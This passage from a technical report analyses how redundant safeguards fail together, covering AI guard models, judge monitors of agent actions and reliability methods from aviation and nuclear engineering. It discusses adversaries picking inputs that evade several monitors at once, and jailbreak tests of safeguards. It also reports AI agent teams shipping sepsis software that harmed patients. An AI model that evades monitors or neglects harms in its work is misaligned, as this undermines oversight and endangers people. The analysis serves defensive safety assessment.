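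To measure shared vulnerability, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested safeguards on 100 harmful requests. They treated one safeguard, a guard model that screens requests and answers, separately because it stopped almost everything. Among the other six, the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. But when they ran the same test twice on the model without any safeguards, the two runs had an average correlation of 0.62. Most of the apparent dependence between safeguards could therefore come from some requests being more likely than others to get an answer.

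The unprotected model was just as useful for measuring joint failures on the same inputs. Two safeguards had a correlation of exactly 1 with each other and with having no safeguard at all, because neither blocked any of the 800 inputs. The guard model failed so rarely that its correlations were close to zero, so they provide little evidence about whether its weaknesses differ from those of the other safeguards.

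Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated the combined failure rate of the six weaker safeguards by counting the requests that had succeeded against all six when each was tested separately.

| Six safeguards without the guard model | Share of harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Product of the six separate rates | About 14% |
| Requests that succeeded in all six separate tests | 47% |
| Assembled system | 57% |
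| Best single safeguard | 65% |

Multiplying the six safeguards' failure rates gives an estimate that is far too low, partly because it counts the model's own tendency to refuse once for each safeguard. Counting the overlap case by case removes most of that error, but the estimate is still ten percentage points below the measured rate. On a second model, the same six safeguards let 6.3% of requests succeed, compared with an estimate of 1.3%.

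Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but chance in the tests may also explain much of it. An adversarial test doesn't succeed every time, and the estimate counts a request as stopped if any of the separate tests happens to fail. Each run on the unprotected model succeeded on about 74% of requests, but with a correlation of 0.62 between runs, two runs would both succeed on only about 67%. That drop would look like the benefit of a second safeguard even if the safeguard had no effect. Three of Alotaibi and Ahmed's four pairs of safeguards had estimates of 65% to 67% but measured rates of 72% to 76%, close to the unprotected model's rate.

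Interactions between the safeguards are clearer in the false refusals. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the seven safeguards separately on 100 harmless requests, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard. The assembled system refused those 60 and another 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. The total of 83 is close to the 81 expected if the safeguards refused requests independently, but this is a coincidence, because their separate refusals overlapped a lot.

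The additional refusals occurred because two of the safeguards change what the model receives. One adds instructions, and the other runs several altered copies of the request and takes a vote. Later modules therefore receive different input than they did when tested alone. The formulas for combining modules remain valid, but they require each module's failure probability inside the assembled system, which may differ from the one measured in separate tests.

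### Adversaries as a common cause

The joint miss rate of two layers depends on which inputs people submit, so an adversary can raise it by choosing inputs. In Littlewood and Miller's model, it is the average of m₁(x)m₂(x) over the dangerous inputs that people submit, where m₁(x) and m₂(x) are the probabilities that the first and second layers miss input x. An adversary who learns from earlier attempts will favour inputs for which m₁(x)m₂(x) is high. If some input gets past both layers every time, the joint miss rate for that adversary can approach 100%, however low it is in ordinary use.

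In Yang's data, for example, the rule layer and Opus both missed seven of the 560 dangerous actions. Someone who picks one of the 560 at random gets past both layers 1.3% of the time, but someone who knows the seven can succeed every time. Someone who doesn't know them but makes 100 independent attempts at the 1.3% rate would still have a 72% chance of finding at least one action that works and can be repeated.

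The adversary's choice of input is then the single cause of the layers failing together. Alotaibi and Ahmed trace this view of the adversary as a common cause to Littlewood and Strigini's *Redundancy and diversity in security* (2004). Using different suppliers or separate hardware does not remove this cause. Layers that work in different ways can make shared weaknesses rarer and harder to find. Operators can also limit how many attempts an adversary gets or, as in Clymer and colleagues' model, respond to the first attempt they catch.

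How well the layers work, and how much their failures overlap, also depends on the adversary. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's main test, 3% of harmful requests succeeded against the guard model, compared with 19% in a second type of test that used about a thirtieth of the computing effort. They recommend describing the adversary when reporting how much the layers' failures differ, and treating a result from a weak adversary as an upper limit on that difference. Yang, who did not test against an adaptive adversary, likewise warns that two nearly independent layers may offer little protection against someone who looks for cases that both miss.

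### Modules that work differently in a team

AI agents can also change how carefully they work when others share the task. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents, one manager and eight programmers, on the same jobs. All the agents ran the same Claude model. In one job, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No solution could do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

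The teams usually chose less safe software than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the sepsis detection rate of the teams' software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agents' software. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. In a second job, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's result on one job therefore did not predict its result on the other.

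Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' transcripts to find out why. Agents tended to keep to their own part of the job. Teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis software on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the harm when they did notice. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap in the sepsis job, but explained the recommender results much less clearly. The model reading the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

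If adding a module makes the others less reliable, the gain from redundancy can disappear even when their failures are independent. Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 10% of dangerous cases, but two reviewers each miss 30% because they count on each other. If their misses are independent, both miss 9% of cases, almost as many as one reviewer alone. Multiplying the solo miss rates would have given an estimate of 1%.

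Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when Srinivasan and colleagues told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Two other changes, used together, worked best: making one agent responsible for the safety of the finished software, with authority to change any part of it, and having the manager write a safety document for the whole team. In the sepsis job, these changes brought the teams' safety scores back into the single agents' range for all five models. In the recommender job, they did so for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind.

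## Calculating when independence has not been shown

Even when nobody has shown that redundant layers fail independently, an analyst can calculate an upper limit on how often they fail together. The table compares six calculations for two layers that each fail on 0.1% of demands. In the last row, a simple module that might never fail replaces one of the layers.

| Method | Further evidence or assumption | Joint failure probability |
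|---|---|---|
| Product rule | The layers fail independently | 0.000001 |
| Worst case | None | 0.001 |
| Joint test | 100,000 shared trials without a joint failure | 0.00003 |
| Beta factor | 5% of failures have a shared cause | 0.00005 |
| Conservative Bayesian bound | 90% confidence that the layers are no worse than independent | 0.0001 |
| Possibly perfect module | 99% confidence that the simple module never fails, plus an allowance of 0.00001 for shared faults | 0.00002 |

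The other five figures are 20 to 1,000 times the product.

### The worst case and the measured rate

In the worst case, the upper Fréchet limit, the probability that all the layers fail together equals the failure probability of the most reliable layer. Calculating this limit requires no joint testing, and it holds whatever is later discovered about shared causes of failure. But the other layers do not lower it, so an operator who relied on it would have no reason to buy a second layer.

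The worst case also depends on a measured miss rate. For Yang's Opus judge, that rate was 10.5%, but the 95% interval extends to about 13%.

Running the layers on the same cases measures how often they miss together, so the second layer can be credited without assuming anything about dependence. The safe figure for this joint miss rate is its upper confidence limit, not the observed rate. For tests with some joint misses, Yang uses the exact 95% interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Its upper end is therefore slightly stricter than the 3/n bound for a test with no joint misses. To show by this standard that the joint miss rate is at most 1%, a tester needs roughly the following numbers of cases.

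| Joint misses in the test | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 370 |
| 1 | 560 |
| 2 | 720 |
| 4 | 1,020 |
| 7 | 1,440 |

Confirming a limit of one failure in a million takes 10,000 times as many test cases as confirming a limit of one in a hundred. Measurement is therefore practical for safeguards that may miss one case in a hundred, but rarely for aircraft systems. Analysts who need to show much lower failure probabilities have to add assumptions.

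### The beta factor

The beta factor, which Yang calls the standard treatment of common cause failure, is the share β of a module's failures that come from a cause that also disables the other modules. The remaining failures count as independent. For two layers that each fail with probability p,

P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p = 0.001 and β = 5%, the first term is 0.00005 and the second is 0.0000009. The total is about fifty times the product, and almost all of it comes from shared causes. A third layer would barely reduce the total, because the first term would stay the same. If β stayed at 5%, making each layer ten times more reliable would reduce the joint failure probability only tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

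Values of β come from failure records or checklists. A checklist in an annex to IEC 61508 gives points for measures such as physical separation, different technologies and staff training. The score determines a β between 0.5% and 5% for control electronics and between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. The points are based on engineering judgement, and the annex covers hardware failures, not design faults in software.

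Estimates from failure records are often not much better, because the records are too short. If 5 of 100 recorded failures had a shared cause, the 95% interval for β runs from 1.6% to 11%, so the joint failure probability is uncertain by a factor of about seven. A β estimated in one industry may also be useless in another. When p is small, β is nearly equal to the correlation between the layers' failures, and the image-recognition networks described earlier had correlations of up to 0.71. The joint misses of Yang's Haiku and Opus judges correspond to a β of about 46%. With the checklist's highest value, 10%, an analyst would have predicted that both judges would miss the same dangerous action about 2% of the time, but this happened for 5.2% of dangerous actions.

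*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to model four designs for a car that drives itself on motorways. In one design, three complete driving channels send their outputs to two voters. The model splits each channel's failure rate into an individual share and a share from common causes, which can disable two channels or all three.

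The result depends on how many channels a shared cause is assumed to disable. Suppose each channel fails on one trip in 1,000 and 5% of its failures have a shared cause. Individual failures disable two or more channels on about 2.7 trips per million. Shared causes add 50 trips per million if they always disable all three channels, but 75 if they always disable exactly two, as in the earlier example of majority voting.

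A joint failure does not always cause an accident, so an analyst needs to know how modules fail together as well as how often. In the model by Drago and colleagues, the car carries out a stored stopping manoeuvre if the voters find no majority, which succeeds with a certain probability. The car becomes unsafe immediately if two faulty channels agree on the same wrong output, or if the only channel still sending commands is faulty.

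To keep their models manageable, Drago and colleagues assume that only complex modules share causes of failure. They assume that simple modules, such as the voters, fail independently and always stop producing output when they fail. This is a strong assumption for the voters, because they are identical and any design fault in one is also in the other. It is reasonable only if formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, has ruled out such faults.

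### An assessor's doubt about independence

Engineers sometimes multiply the failure probabilities anyway and argue that their figures for the individual modules are cautious enough to make up for some dependence. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) describes a real protection system whose engineers argued this way. The system was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a million, and the engineers claimed failure probabilities of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² for its two channels, which multiply to exactly 10⁻⁶.

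Littlewood and Povyakalo object that this argument relies on caution about one quantity to offset optimism about another, without measuring either. They ask the assessor for one more number, the doubt d, which is the probability that the channels fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

With probability 1 − d, the joint failure probability is at most the product p_A × p_B. Otherwise it could be as high as the better channel's failure probability. The most pessimistic belief that fits these statements puts all the probability at those two limits, so

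P(both fail) ≤ (1 − d) × p_A × p_B + d × min(p_A, p_B)

For two channels at 0.001 and a doubt of 10%, the bound is about 0.0001. Nearly all of it comes from the doubt.

Tests of the complete system can reduce the bound. Suppose the system handles 2,000 demands without failing. If the channels always failed together, the chance of this result would be only 14%, so the assessor can give that possibility less weight by using *Bayes' theorem*, the rule for revising probabilities from evidence. Under the most pessimistic remaining belief, the doubtful part now has a joint failure probability of 0.00054 instead of 0.001. The bound falls to 0.00002, and the doubt from 10% to under 4%.

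The calculation can also be reversed to find the largest initial doubt compatible with a claim. The table lists these values for a system target of one failure in a million demands. The first row follows from the formula above, and the others come from Littlewood and Povyakalo.

| System demands without failure | Channels at 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴ | Both channels at 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
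| 10,000 | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| 50,000 | 11.3% | 12.4% |
| 100,000 | 21.1% | 22.9% |

These figures weaken the engineers' argument. In the second column, the product of the channel claims is ten times further below the target, but the assessor can tolerate hardly any more doubt. Testing helps much more, and 50,000 tests are realistic for some systems. Developers proposed that many for a British reactor design.

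The weak point of this calculation is its estimate of the doubt about independence. Littlewood and Povyakalo found safety engineers willing to say things like "I am 90% confident", but they question whether such numbers mean much. Their only empirical estimate comes from Knight and Leveson's experiment. A statistical test found no sign that dependence was worse than independence in 139 of 162 pairs of programs. The other 23 pairs suggest a doubt of about 14%.

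That estimate is probably too low, because dependence can go undetected. Six of the 27 programs never failed, so pairs that include them could not have shown any dependence. In the 2026 repetition with coding agents, 120 of the 1,128 possible pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, so the doubt would be at least 11% for a random pair and at least 57% for a random pair from the 210 in which both programs had failures.

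The method also treats the channels' own failure probabilities as known, and its bound is conservative only for the average. Littlewood and Povyakalo therefore think it is best used to challenge other people's claims. A regulator can take the claimed figures and the number of clean tests, work out how small the doubt would have to be, and ask whether anyone can justify it. Operators could supply better evidence by recording every time one channel fails and the other works, but Littlewood and Povyakalo knew of no such published records.

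### A module that may be perfect

Multiplication is valid again if one module is so simple that it may have no faults. Littlewood and Rushby developed this idea from the Sizewell B reactor, which has two shutdown systems. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody could plausibly claim it was fault-free. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

A is the complex module and B is the simple one. p_A is the probability that A fails on a demand, and p_B is the probability that B is *imperfect*, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand. The argument has four steps.

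1. The system fails only if both modules fail. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Nobody knows how often an imperfect B would fail, so assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever A does. Then P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
3. B's imperfection is a fixed property of B and does not vary from one demand to the next. Learning that B is imperfect therefore reveals nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand, so P(A fails | B is imperfect) = p_A.
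4. It follows that P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

The third step does not work for two ordinary modules, because a demand on which B *fails* is probably hard for A too. Differences in difficulty between demands do not cause this problem here, because step 2 already assumes that an imperfect B fails on every demand on which A fails.

Assessors do not know p_A and p_B exactly, and their beliefs about the two may be connected. If A fails in testing, an assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so trust B less as well. To allow for this, Littlewood and Rushby reserve a probability C for faults common to both modules and assume that any such fault makes the system fail every time. The bound becomes

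P(system fails) ≤ C + P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's average estimates. With C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², the result is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both modules to 10⁻⁴ would reduce the product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵.

An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005 had a fault of the kind that C represents. Two of its engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever was rated healthier, but the selected computer could not send its commands. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the warning system blocked its alarm unless both computers had failed. A mistake in the rules for rating a computer's health therefore disabled both the pumping and the independent warning.

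Assessors can also state confidence levels instead of averages. If they are 95% sure that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% sure that p_B is too, they can be at least 85% sure that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. Littlewood and Rushby summarise this as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". The remaining 15% may matter more than the claim, because the calculation places no limit on how often the system fails if one of the assumptions is wrong.

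Evidence that a module is perfect can come from formal verification, testing and the simplicity of the design. A proof alone is not enough, because the specification may be wrong. A single failure in the final tests disproves the claim of perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the module entirely. They suggest that values of P_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ are credible, but acknowledge that assessors have no experience in estimating such values.

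This rules out most AI safeguards. An AI judge is far too complex, and Yang's rule layer is simpler but far from perfect. A narrower module could qualify, such as one of Srivastava's examples, a check on a company's server that rejects refunds above a limit, whatever the language model writes. This check might be perfect at stopping large refunds, but it would not stop other dangerous actions.

### Single-failure rules and ceilings on claims

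Regulators also limit how far safety can depend on a product of calculated probabilities. The FAA requires designers of large aircraft to assume that any single element can fail during a flight, however low its calculated probability of failure, and to ensure that the failure would not be catastrophic. The FAA exempts failures that any experienced person would agree will not happen, but it does not allow probability calculations in that judgement.

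The FAA's definition of a single failure includes any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. If two backup systems might fail from the same cause, their failures count as one until the manufacturer shows otherwise. To show independence, manufacturers look for shared causes, including fires, leaking fluids, lost power, sensors that supply several systems, and mistakes in requirements or maintenance. They then separate or isolate the modules. The FAA warns that looking only at the most common ways a part can fail may not be enough. One of its examples is an intermittent short circuit that also prevents the monitor from noticing the fault.

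The rule protects against wrongly multiplying failure probabilities even if nobody can estimate β, but it does not provide a failure probability for the system. It also depends on engineers thinking of the relevant causes. Under this rule, neither pair of AI safeguards in the assessment below would count as two layers, because Haiku and Opus clearly fail together and Yang's tests did not establish that the rule layer and Opus fail independently.

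British nuclear assessors have set a lower limit on the failure probability that can be claimed for a system, and adding redundant modules cannot take a claim below it. Littlewood and Rushby reported in 2011 that UK assessors commonly accepted no claim better than about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system. In civil nuclear power, the recommended limit for common cause failures was 10⁻⁵ per demand. Under that limit, if two layers each had a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, the accepted figure would be 10⁻⁵, a thousand times higher than their product of 10⁻⁸.

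A ceiling is crude because it treats carefully and carelessly separated pairs alike, but it prevents anyone from arguing the allowance for unknown shared faults down to nothing. It is also closer to aviation's 10⁻⁹ per hour than it seems. A shutdown system that faces one demand a year and fails on 10⁻⁵ of demands fails about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour on average.

### A full assessment of two pairs of safeguards

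Suppose an AI agent proposes 100 harmful actions a year and its operator can accept an average of one a year being carried out. The joint miss rate, which is the share of harmful actions that all the safeguards miss, can then be at most 1%. At a rate of 1%, two or more harmful actions would still be carried out in about a quarter of years. To limit the number to one or none in 95% of years, the operator would need a joint miss rate of about 0.36%.

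The operator is considering two pairs of safeguards from Yang's study: the rule layer with the Opus judge, and the Haiku judge with the Opus judge. The figures assume that human reviewers stop every harmful action that a safeguard escalates. Since there are 100 harmful actions a year, each percentage is also the expected number carried out each year.

| Calculation | Rules and Opus | Haiku and Opus |
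|---|---|---|
| Product of the two miss rates | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Measured joint miss rate | 1.25% (7 of 560) | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Upper end of the 95% interval | 2.6% | 7.3% |
| Worst case | 10.5% | 10.5% |

Neither pair meets the 1% target by any of these calculations. The beta factor and the Bayesian bound never give a figure below the product, so they cannot bring either pair within the target. The calculations support only weaker claims of at most 2.6 harmful actions a year for the rules with Opus and at most 7.3 for the two judges.

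Multiplying the failure probabilities would also have led the operator to choose the wrong pair. The product makes the two judges look slightly safer than the rules with Opus, but they let through four times as many dangerous actions in the test. If the operator could accept three missed dangerous actions a year, both pairs would qualify based on the product, but only the rules with Opus would qualify based on the upper limit.

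More tests of the same pair are unlikely to help. If the true joint miss rate of the rules and Opus is near the measured 1.25%, a larger test will only show more clearly that it is above 1%. Adding layers is more promising.

| Safeguards | Missed by all, of 560 | Measured rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 1.25% | 2.6% |
| Four judges, no rules | 5 | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Rules and the three Claude judges | 4 | 0.7% | 1.8% |
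| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 0.4% | 1.3% |

The measured rate at which all five layers miss the same case is well below 1%, but its upper limit is slightly above 1%. A larger test could bring that limit below 1%. With four joint misses in 1,120 cases, it would fall to 0.9%, but with five it would still be just above 1%. The product of the five miss rates is about 3.6 in a million, almost a thousand times lower than the measured rate.

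The four judges without the rules depend heavily on human reviewers. If nobody reviews escalations, they miss 19 of the 560 actions instead of 5, while the five layers together still miss 2. More layers also stop more harmless actions. The three Claude judges raised false alarms on 16, 4 and 18 of 379 harmless actions, so together they would stop between 4.7% and 10% of those actions.

Changing a judge's version can matter as much as adding a layer. In Yang's repeat with fixed versions, the reported figures imply that only one of the 560 dangerous actions got past both the rule layer and an older Sonnet model. The upper limit on their joint miss rate is 0.99%, which just meets the target. But the older Sonnet also raised false alarms on 20% of harmless actions, and without human reviewers the pair would have missed at least three dangerous actions, too many to meet the target.

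An operator who picks this pair because it scored best should test it again on new cases, since the best of several results is partly due to luck. Even if the pair's true joint miss rate is one in 560, it has only about a 74% chance of passing another test of the same size.

The operator could also reduce the number of harmful proposals, for example by withdrawing permissions that the agent rarely needs. With the rules and Opus, the upper limit of 2.6% allows 38 harmful proposals a year, compared with only 13 for the two judges. Reducing the number works only if the remaining proposals are no harder to catch than the ones in the test.

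Any of these conclusions can change when the kind of case changes. In the areas that the rule layer was not written for, Yang's figures imply that Opus missed only one of 87 dangerous actions, and that the rules missed it too. The joint miss rate was 1.1%, about the same as before, but the rules did nothing to lower it. The upper limit rises to 6.2% because there were so few cases.

The safeguards do much worse on the risky code from another research team. Of 558 pieces, the rule layer failed to stop 431 and the best judge failed to stop 336. These failures add up to 767, which is 209 more than the number of pieces, so at least 209 pieces, or 37%, must have got past both. Some of these misses may reflect disagreements about what counts as dangerous, because the test required every piece to be blocked and counted a warning as a miss.

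If the operator accepts the labels, even a few such cases would make the system miss its target. With three a year, the agent would carry out an average of at least 1.1 harmful actions, even if the safeguards caught everything else. With 10 such cases and 90 like those in the main test, the rules and a judge as good as Opus would let through about five a year. The operator therefore needs to track what kinds of harmful actions the agent proposes and recalculate when the mix changes. Srivastava also suggests giving each test result an expiry date, so that an old result doesn't stay in use indefinitely after an unnoticed change.
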